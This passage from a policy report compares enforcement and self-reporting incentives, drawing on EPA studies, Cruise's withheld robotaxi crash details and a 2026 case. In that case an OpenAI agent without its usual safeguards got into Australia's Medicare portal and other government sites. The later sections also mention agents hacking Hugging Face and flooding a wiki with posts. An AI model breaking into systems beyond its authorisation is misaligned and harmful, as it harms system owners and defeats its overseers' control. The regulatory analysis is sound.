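The weakness of this arrangement is that a firm in the good group expects a fine of only 10, so it violates until the regulator catches it. With these numbers, the firm complies only while it is in the target group, which is about 31% of the time. Still, the regulator gets this compliance by inspecting an average of 29% of such firms in each round. None would comply even if it inspected all of them half the time and always charged 300.

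If incident disclosure were regulated this way, developers with clean records would hide their incidents. To make the same firms comply while they are in the good group too, the regulator would need a fine of at least 1,000 for that group. Harrington's scheme suits a regulator whose legislature won't authorize a fine that large, but it is a poor substitute for the fine.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of the firm for money. With the numbers above, a perfectly calculating player would never comply in the good group and always comply in the target group. The students complied 11% of the time in the good group and 63% in the target group. They also violated more when compliance cost more or release was less likely, as the theory predicts, but their behaviour changed gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. If an AI regulator set its penalties just above the calculated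 threshold, many firms probably still wouldn't comply.

Harrington also assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) shows that his results need not hold without those assumptions. Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) explains the puzzle differently, using a model in which the agency tolerates violations in some settings to gain compliance in others. An AI regulator might similarly overlook a late report from a developer that was cooperating on safety testing, though outsiders would find it hard to tell such a bargain from neglect.

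### What escalation is worth

Blundell and colleagues studied the benefit of escalation in practice, using quarterly data on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from the start of 2007 to the autumn of 2013. About 88% of the plants were never out of compliance, and only 4% were ever high priority violators.

In the model, a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now but makes the plant likelier to return to compliance. Inspections and fines rose more steeply with a plant's status in some regions and industries than in others, so the economists could compare plants' responses to estimate how much they disliked each kind of regulatory attention. The most common type of plant disliked investing as much as a $450,000 fine, and disliked each quarter as a high priority violator as much as a $5,600 fine, on top of any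 actual fines and inspections. Another type, about 17% of plants, disliked investing only half as much and high priority status seven times as much.

They then used these estimates to simulate what plants would do under other policies. The figures are averages per plant per quarter, and "damage" is the estimated cost of the plant's air pollution to society.

| Policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Share of plants at high priority |
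|---|---|---|---|
| Actual escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fines for all violators, damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Double fines for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
| Fines equal to the extra damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

If EPA replaced escalating penalties with uniform fines and collected the same total amount, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its actual level, EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines.

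Escalation achieves this because plants differ in ways the regulator can't see. A plant that can fix its problem cheaply does so while it is a regular violator and fines are low. One with higher costs waits until it becomes a high priority violator, when heavier sanctions make the investment worthwhile. A uniform fine high enough to make the high-cost plants invest would be higher than necessary for the others. When the economists assumed that all plants had the same costs, escalation made less difference.

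These are large effects with wide margins of error. The $4.04 million estimate has a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true increase in damage could be half as large. The simulation of uniform fines also removes the stigma of high priority status, so fines alone don't account for the whole 164%. Nobody has tried the uniform policy on real plants, and the model assumes that plants correctly judge their chances of inspections and fines. The data miss small improvements in how plants operate, so the study may understate the benefit of escalation.

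Doubling the top fines would reduce damage by only about 3%, because the EPA's fines were already about 13 times higher for high priority violators than for regular ones. An AI law that fines every late report the same amount would probably gain more from adding steps to its fines than from raising the maximum.

The last row of the table is relevant to Karen Yeung's complaint that responsive regulation ties sanctions to cooperation instead of harm. Fines that matched the harm would cut pollution damage by 14%, so EPA's lenience towards first offenders does lead to more damage. But EPA would have to collect 173 times as much in fines, and few agencies have the political support to do that.

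Escalating penalties based on a firm's record also requires enough past violations to show a pattern. An air polluter can have several violations in a year, while a frontier developer may have one reportable incident or none. A regulator could wait a long time for a pattern to emerge, which is another reason to raise the penalty with each missed deadline.

### How one fine affects other plants

Scholz's and Harrington's models both treat a sanction as a matter between the regulator and one firm, but other firms also see it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, measured how those other firms reacted, using records from 1988 to 1996 for 217 large American pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions. Regulators found 423 violations of the limits on two common water pollutants and imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

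In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Almost all of this came from the regulator's reputation, which reduced violations by 64% at fined and unfined mills alike. The fined mill's additional response brought the total to 67%. In the second year, the reputation effect shrank to about 27% and was no longer statistically significant.

The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by another 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by less than a tenth. The effect of small fines seems to conflict with Ayres and Braithwaite's view that they merely annoyed firms, and with the case of Massey Energy, which ignored steady fines at Upper Big Branch. The difference may be that paper mills were rarely fined. A mill whose neighbour paid $48,000 learned that the regulator was prepared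 to act, while Massey's managers, who received hundreds of citations in a year, learned nothing new from another one.

Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices and orders that carried no fine. That is a problem for the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid, which rely on warnings. The study did not examine phone calls or other informal persuasion, and with only 44 formal actions it could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a warning letter is probably effective only if the regulator has recently fined a firm.

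The most serious doubt is about the data, because the mills measured their own discharges and reported them every month. A fine might have made them report fewer violations without polluting any less. The economists checked for this and found that mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine, and that missing reports showed no suspicious pattern. Employees who falsified a report also risked jail. But inspectors had to discuss their visits with managers beforehand, so the comparison would have missed a mill that cleaned up briefly for the inspector and falsified its other reports.

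A regulator of frontier developers should expect a fine against one firm to strongly influence the others, because there are few of them and they follow each other's legal troubles closely. Fining a firm for hiding an incident gives its competitors a reason to report theirs, but fining it heavily for an incident it reported promptly gives them a reason to keep quiet.

### When a firm should report itself

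Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large a discount a regulator has to offer. Let p be the detection probability, F the penalty if the regulator discovers the violation, and s the penalty if the firm reports it first. A firm that stays silent pays F with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is p × F. A firm that reports pays s for certain. If it weighs only expected cost, it reports when

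s ≤ pF.

Suppose the regulator discovers 30% of hidden violations and fines the firm $2 million for each one. A firm that hides a violation then pays $600,000 on average. It will report the violation if the penalty for a reported violation is $500,000, but not if it is $800,000. The discount for self-reporting has to be at least 70%, which is the share of hidden violations that the regulator misses. If the regulator discovers only 5% of them, the discount has to be at least 95%.

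A discount for self-reporting doesn't encourage violations if the reduced penalty s is exactly $600,000, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule then expects to pay $600,000 whether it plans to confess or to hide. A larger discount does weaken deterrence. If firms that report themselves pay only $100,000, a firm that can save $300,000 by breaking the rule will break it and then report itself.

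Self-reporting also saves inspections. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have committed a violation. Without self-reporting, a regulator that inspects 30% of firms makes 30 visits and catches 12 violators on average. If all 40 violators report, the regulator can inspect the other 60 firms at the same rate with only 18 visits. Total penalties stay the same, because 40 firms pay $600,000 each instead of 12 paying $2 million each. Arun Malik identified a drawback in his 1993 analysis of self-reporting by polluters: the regulator audits less often but has to penalise more often. If each penalty takes months of legal work, the saving may disappear.

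The rule leaves out several things that matter to real firms. One is the cost of putting the problem right. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, reviews models by Robert Innes in which a firm that reports must also repair the damage, while a silent firm does so only if caught. With a repair cost of k, the firm compares s + k with p(F + k), and reports when

s ≤ pF − (1 − p)k.

In the example, a $500,000 repair lowers the highest workable penalty for reporting from $600,000 to $250,000. If the repair costs more than about $857,000, the firm won't report even if there is no penalty for reporting. An AI developer could be in this position if it expects to have to withdraw a profitable model after reporting an incident.

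Firms also differ in how likely they think they are to be caught. If the regulator sets the self-reporting penalty s at $500,000, a firm that puts its chance of detection at 10% will not report, because it expects silence to cost only $200,000. The firms that report are disproportionately those that expected to be caught, so a discount tends to bring in the violations the regulator was most likely to find anyway.

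Firms may also spend money on concealment, which the simple rule ignores. Stafford notes that in another of Innes's models, self-reporting reduces this waste, because a firm that plans to report has no reason to hide the evidence.

### EPA's Audit Policy

EPA put the idea into practice in December 1995 with its Audit Policy, which offers lower penalties to firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. According to Stafford's 2007 account, EPA waived the punitive part of the penalty entirely if a firm met nine conditions:

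1. The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a systematic programme of self-checks.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that revealed it.
3. The firm told EPA within 21 days of discovering it.
4. It did so before anyone announced an inspection or investigation or gave notice of a lawsuit.
5. It repaired any harm and corrected the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems made that impossible.
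6. It worked out why the violation happened and took steps to prevent another.
7. The facility had not had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, nor had the parent company's other facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The firm cooperated and handed over the documents EPA asked for.

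A firm that met every condition except systematic discovery got a 75% discount. EPA also promised not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that acted in good faith, as long as no actual harm had occurred. It originally required disclosure within 10 days, then extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000. In 2015 the agency opened an online portal for disclosures.

Two of these conditions would cause problems in an AI law. If the law required developers to monitor their systems for incidents, a rule like the second condition would deny the discount for nearly everything the monitoring found. Under the 21-day limit, a firm that reports a day late loses the whole discount. A discount that shrank with each week of delay would avoid this.

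The Audit Policy never waived the money a firm saved by breaking the rules. This keeps firms from violating on purpose and then confessing, but it also means that the discount is worth most for violations that saved the firm very little. Take two invented cases, each with a 30% chance of detection:

| | Skipped water samples | Postponed pollution equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
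| Punitive part of the penalty | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost of silence | $18,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of reporting, full waiver | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of reporting, 75% discount | $22,500 | $1,125,000 |

The firm that skipped the samples reports if it qualifies for the full waiver, but keeps quiet if it found the problem by chance and qualifies for only 75%. The firm that postponed the equipment keeps quiet in either case, although its violation probably matters more to the public.

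### What firms disclosed

The evidence fits this prediction. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined every case in the Audit Policy's docket from 1994 to 1999 and compared the disclosed violations with those that regulators had detected. Stafford reports that more than 90% of the disclosed violations were failures of reporting or record-keeping, and that the typical one was relatively minor.

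These disclosures had some value, since a regulator that relies on firms' records has good reason to care about missing ones. But the policy was evidently not bringing in many serious pollution cases. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the discount and the cost of auditing may explain this. They also raise the possibility that firms were disclosing minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract officials from something worse.

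The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what violations the firms found but didn't report. Well-run firms may have had nothing serious to report. The violations that regulators detected aren't a representative sample either, since inspectors look hardest for serious ones.

### Whether disclosure bought fewer inspections

If firms were using minor disclosures to keep inspectors away, inspections of those firms should have fallen afterwards. EPA had declined to promise fewer inspections, calling such a commitment "fraught with legal and policy obstacles", but its website suggested that self-policing could make formal investigations unnecessary.

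Stafford tested the idea with enforcement and disclosure data on American hazardous waste facilities, using a model that adds self-reporting to Harrington's two groups. A firm that discloses an accidental violation may move from the target group to the good group, so it gets fewer inspections later as well as a lower penalty now. If having fewer inspections is worth V to the firm, it will report when s ≤ pF + V, so it may report even when the expected penalty is lower for staying silent.

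Regulators were less likely to inspect facilities after they disclosed. The reduction was smaller for facilities with good compliance records, which makes sense if regulators already inspected them rarely. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose, as the rule s ≤ pF predicts, because p is higher for them.

These results suggest that the firms with the most to gain from disclosing were those with bad records and frequent inspections. Such a firm could report a missing form and then face somewhat less scrutiny of its tanks and drains. Stafford concludes that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement, but the data can't show how many did so. Inspectors may also have had other reasons to visit disclosers less often. For example, managers who disclosed may already have been correcting problems that the researcher couldn't observe.

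An AI regulator could reduce the temptation by giving credit according to how much officials learn from a report. A developer that describes how its agent got into another company's system has given officials useful information, and might reasonably expect fewer routine audits of that part of its operations. A developer that reports a mislabelled log file should get only a lower penalty for that error.

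### Whether disclosers polluted less

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a broad dataset on the Audit Policy's users. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for disclosing, apparently because they felt watched and thought disclosure was safe.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found, as Stafford had, that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed. They also found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that the regulators' trust was mostly deserved, which is better for the policy than what the red-herring theory implies.

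Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company that appoints a more careful environmental manager is likely to report old violations and reduce pollution at about the same time, and it might have reduced pollution just as much without the discount. Recent enforcement could also explain both the disclosure and the reduction, given how strongly the paper mills responded to fines. A facility that inspectors visit less often will have fewer violations on its record even if its conduct hasn't changed, so measured emissions are better evidence of improvement than a clean inspection history.

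Selection bias matters less if the regulator only wants to know where to send its inspectors. Disclosure can be a useful sign of a well-run firm whether or not it made the firm better, as long as badly run firms don't learn to imitate it. To guard against that, a regulator could keep inspecting a random sample of the firms that disclose and compare what it finds with what they reported.

Of these results, AI regulators should take the link between enforcement and disclosure most seriously. In the formula, the effect of a discount depends entirely on p and F. If developers think a hidden incident will almost certainly stay hidden, pF is close to zero, and even waiving the whole penalty gives them very little reason to report.

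## Cruise: a robotaxi company that withheld part of an accident

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, withheld part of what happened in an accident, even though it was almost certain to come out. Firefighters had freed the victim from under one of its cars, the car's cameras had recorded everything, and more than 100 employees knew the details by the next morning. Four authorities sanctioned Cruise between October 2023 and November 2024, so the case shows what each sanction was for and how much it mattered.

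### The accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour.

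Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, shows that news of the dragging spread quickly inside the company. An engineering director posted about it in the emergency chat at 3:45 a.m. A 45-second video of it reached the same chat at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

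By then executives were preoccupied with the press. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car and left out the driver who fled. Cruise showed reporters a shorter video that ended at impact and told them its car had stopped immediately. Its communications staff were still saying this well into the afternoon, hours after senior members of the team knew it was wrong.

### What each authority heard

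Cruise answered to three main regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety across the country. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues permits to carry passengers in them.

The staff who briefed officials on 3 October planned to play the full video and then take questions. They did not plan to mention the dragging themselves, because they thought the video would make it clear.

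| Authority | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the dragging, then a written report that omitted it | 3 October |
| DMV | A video that, according to the DMV, ended before the dragging; most of the Cruise staff present said they had played all of it | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
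| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times; Cruise confirmed the dragging when asked | Watched it on 3 October |

Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise probably played the full video for the DMV, but that a bad internet connection may have hidden the crucial part. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The Cruise employee who called the CPUC recalled offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst said in a declaration (CPUC, 2023) that the employee made no such offer and told her the car had stopped immediately.

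The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because a bad internet connection could not have affected them. NHTSA asked on the form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report. Before filing the second report a week later, he asked colleagues for any news about the accident or the injured woman. One replied that there was none, referring only to her medical condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, a day after describing it to NHTSA in a recall notice.

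The omission came out because people outside Cruise knew about the dragging. On 6 October *Forbes* quoted a city politician who said the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise had declined to comment. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed officials a six-camera version without the front views, where the movement was clearest. It uploaded the original only after they objected. At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

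Any one agency might have missed the dragging if Cruise had spoken only to it. When several agencies compare what a company told them, they are more likely to detect an omission, even without extra inspections. An AI developer that reports to a single office does not face this check.

### Muddle or concealment

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. The best evidence that Cruise did not intend to mislead is that it sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after meeting with the agency, and showed it to the city's agencies the same afternoon. A company determined to hide the dragging from California's regulators would hardly have given other officials proof of it.

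Some of the evidence is less favorable to Cruise. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that the deputy general counsel regarded the dragging as the "Biggest issue candidly". That morning the paralegal sent the deputy general counsel a draft report that didn't mention it. After the NHTSA meeting, another lawyer wrote that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Employees told the investigators, mostly at second hand, that a colleague had felt lucky the DMV didn't notice. Nobody called either agency that day to say what it had missed.

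The omission probably began as muddle. Once staff realised that officials had missed the dragging, however, saying nothing was a choice.

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors (GM), and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted a harsher account, admitting that it gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company settling a criminal charge has reasons to accept the prosecutors' wording, so the admission doesn't prove that any particular employee meant to deceive. But it means Cruise can no longer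 rely on Quinn Emanuel's finding as its own position.

Luu, who summarized the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. If that is right, other AI firms are likely to make the same mistakes when they first have to answer to a safety regulator.

### The sanctions in order

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Legal basis |
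|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits | For the testing permit, state rules on unreasonable risk to the public (title 13, section 227.42) |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Public Utilities Code, section 5378(b), at $7,500 a day |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of oversight | Federal vehicle safety law (49 U.S.C. 30165), for breach of the crash-reporting order |
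| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation |

The California DMV (2023) gave two reasons for suspending Cruise's testing permit: a Cruise car had moved with a person underneath it, so other Cruise cars might do the same, and Cruise's silence about the movement had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) also lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds for the two suspensions. The suspensions took effect immediately and had no set length, though Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain, among other things, why it hadn't shared complete footage at the start.

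The CPUC counted 15 days between the phone call and Cruise's full account. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, a CPUC judge told Cruise to explain why it shouldn't pay more, and suggested $112,500 or another amount under different sections of the code. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million. Cruise eventually agreed to pay $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the most the commission could impose, and to send the commission more collision reports. The penalty grew with each day that Cruise withheld the full account, but the daily rate was so low that it would have taken 200 days for Cruise to owe the CPUC as much as it later paid NHTSA.

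NHTSA's *Consent Order* did more to change how Cruise reported. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports, meet officials every 90 days, and update them on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise also checked its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but the missing details suggest that incomplete reporting was not limited to one chaotic day.

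NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at $1.5 million. Under the law, each day that a required report is missing or incomplete can count as a separate violation. Cruise's first report stayed incomplete for 31 days and its second for about 23. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the maximum as $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, the maximum for the two reports is just over $1.5 million, so Cruise may have paid close to it.

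Prosecutors filed the charge, but under the Justice Department's agreement with Cruise, they will pursue it only if the company breaks the terms within three years. They gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and parting with the employees it held responsible. The agreement follows the logic of tit-for-tat, since Cruise got milder treatment once it began to cooperate, and prosecutors can still pursue the charge if it stops.

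### What the permit was worth

The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman nearly four times as much, $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Losing the right to operate cost far more than either. Within days of the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city, and it then recalled all 950 of its driving systems to fix the software. In December 2023 it laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees, as CBT News reported, and much of its senior leadership left. According to a headline in EVMagz, GM later planned to put another $850 million into the company, about 400 times the total fines.

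The DMV did not cause all of these losses. Its order applied only in California, and Cruise chose to stop operating elsewhere. The accident alone might have forced a recall. Still, the suspension was clearly the sanction that mattered to Cruise, whose chief executive called the head of the DMV to try to prevent it.

Cruise recovered slowly. Its state permit to carry passengers was still suspended in June 2024, NBC Bay Area reported. By November it was testing on public roads again, with human drivers on board. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The announcement came less than three months into NHTSA's two years of oversight and soon left the agency little to oversee. The suspension may have contributed to GM's decision by keeping Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads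 while its competitors kept operating, but nobody can separate that effect from the cost of the business.

### Why the severest sanction came first

Licence suspension is one level below the top of the enforcement pyramid. Cruise reached it in three weeks, and the fines followed eight to 13 months later. By then the company had replaced the people responsible, so the fines could do little to correct its behaviour.

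A critic of the DMV could call this a failure of calibration. The department had no warning letter or fine on record against Cruise for this omission before it acted. It accused Cruise of showing an incomplete video, an accusation Quinn Emanuel later thought was probably untrue, and it went ahead even though executives asked for one more day to talk. Asking for a hearing would not have paused the order, and because the order had no set length, Cruise couldn't tell how soon good behaviour would be rewarded. The provision the DMV quoted offers only suspension or revocation, so the department seems to have had the kind of pyramid Baldwin and Black warn about, with its middle steps missing. Watching Cruise lose its permit may also make other robotaxi companies slower to volunteer bad news, much as fear of a closure order may have delayed the Sago mine managers' call to their regulator.

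The DMV's defenders can reply that it was responding to a dangerous car as well as to Cruise's failure to disclose. On 3 October Cruise's safety and engineering staff had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could fix the defect in the software, and two senior executives decided against it. A month later Cruise recalled the software because of that defect. Cruise might have deserved a temporary suspension even if it had described the dragging in its first phone call.

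Another defence of the suspension is that the department lets a company run driverless cars on public roads because it believes the company's account of how they behave. If that account leaves out the most alarming part of an accident, in this case the car dragging a pedestrian 20 feet, the department can't trust the rest of it either. Officials also tried some persuasion before the suspension. They met Cruise, asked for the footage and objected when they got the wrong version.

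The suspension was justified, mainly by the danger Cruise's software posed, but the DMV weakened its case for urgency by taking 11 days to act after it received the full video. It would have done better to suspend the permits until Cruise fixed the software, with a published test for getting them back, and to address the omission separately, through a large fine and an audit of Cruise's past reports. NHTSA eventually dealt with the omission this way, but almost a year after the accident.

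Cruise had already lost its permit when it received its first fine, so the case is a poor guide to how a fine alone affects a company that withholds information. This limits its relevance to AI developers, most of which hold no licence that a regulator could suspend.

### Federal crash reporting since 2025

The federal reporting duty that Cruise broke is now less demanding. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order covers driverless cars as well as driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. In 2023 companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. Since 16 June 2025 they have had five days to make the first report (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies report driverless cars' less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The new administration kept the order's basic structure, although Sidley's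 *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that it would repeal the order. Consumer Reports objected that the changes did little about under-reporting.

Five days give a company more time to get the facts to whoever writes the report. More time alone would not have solved Cruise's problem, because its second report, a week after the first, repeated the omission. Under the order, the five days start as soon as a company receives information about a crash, even from a news story, whether or not it has verified it, whereas American mine operators' 15 minutes start only when they realise what has happened. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations of the order is about $139 million, roughly 90 times what Cruise paid.

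Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential, including the written description of the crash, which is where Cruise left out the dragging. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), supports renewing the programme but objects to these redactions. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same concern about three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

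Redaction prevents witnesses, local officials and reporters from noticing that a description is incomplete, although NHTSA can still read the full descriptions and investigate. In San Francisco, a local politician's account was the first to contradict Cruise's in public.

NHTSA has also looked into late reporting, opening an audit of Tesla in August 2025 after finding that the company had filed numerous crash reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An audit can test that explanation by comparing when Tesla received the crash data with when it filed its reports.

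## OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal: a late report and the government's response

Cruise had a legal duty to report its accident, and it held permits that regulators could suspend. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no such duty or permits in Australia when one of its AI agents got into a government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI reported the intrusion voluntarily, but not until September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The Australian government had no obvious penalty to impose for the delay. Two months after the email, the government promised a new AI regulator and agreed to consider new criminal offences.

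### What the agent reached

The portal belongs to Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance system, Medicare. It holds non-sensitive statistics such as spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events in order from these documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

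OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, other personal information or login details, had deleted anything, or had kept a way to get back in.

The agent also reached three other government systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

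Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. He is probably right, but outsiders can't check, because the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own agent and from a government inquiry whose findings remain secret. OpenAI and the government, which ran the vulnerable portal, both benefit if the public thinks the breach was small.

### Where the 92 days went

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of that delay.

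| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fails to detect the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but tells nobody in Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The email sits in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Services Australia checks the email before telling the Prime Minister's office | 11 to 19 September | About 7.5 days |

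The first two figures are approximate because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have known about it earlier. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review followed revelations that OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Without those revelations, OpenAI might never have found the Australian breach.

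Although searching billions of runs is hard, OpenAI had good reason to watch this agent closely at the time, because it had sent the agent to do research on the internet without its usual safeguards. Money may be part of the explanation. Reviewing its agents' activity costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, according to a headline on Bot Mutiny. At that rate, review would cost over $180 million a year, so a developer facing only a modest fine for late reports would save money by not reviewing its agents' activity.

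The 29 days after detection are harder to excuse. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and published their findings the day before. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then it had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and it reported the breach five days later. Embarrassment over the wiki may have prompted the report, though the timing alone isn't proof.

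OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September and described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the cybersecurity team's daily inbox check the following afternoon. OpenAI knew how to reach officials. Emails released by the federal industry department (DISR, 2026) show that the company's representative had written to an official there in August 2025, four days before OpenAI planned to announce an Australian office.

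Services Australia was also slow to act. Its staff began checking OpenAI's claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, but the news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute until about Saturday. The email's wording may have misled staff into treating it as a tip about a possible weakness, although OpenAI had also described what its agent did on the server. The agency had earlier agreed to ten recommendations from the national auditor, ANAO, on managing cyber incidents, so it already knew that its procedures needed improvement.

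A 72-hour reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If the deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. With the same slow detection and the same nine days inside the government, the Prime Minister's office would still have heard 66 days after the breach. To cut the rest, Australia would need to require developers to monitor their agents, and it would need an official contact point that is staffed at night and at weekends.

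### OpenAI's explanation and promises

Albanese had made the breach public by 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*.

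In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the unauthorised access and its response. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again in person to a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said that in retrospect they should have gone directly to government officials. White reports this evidence in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

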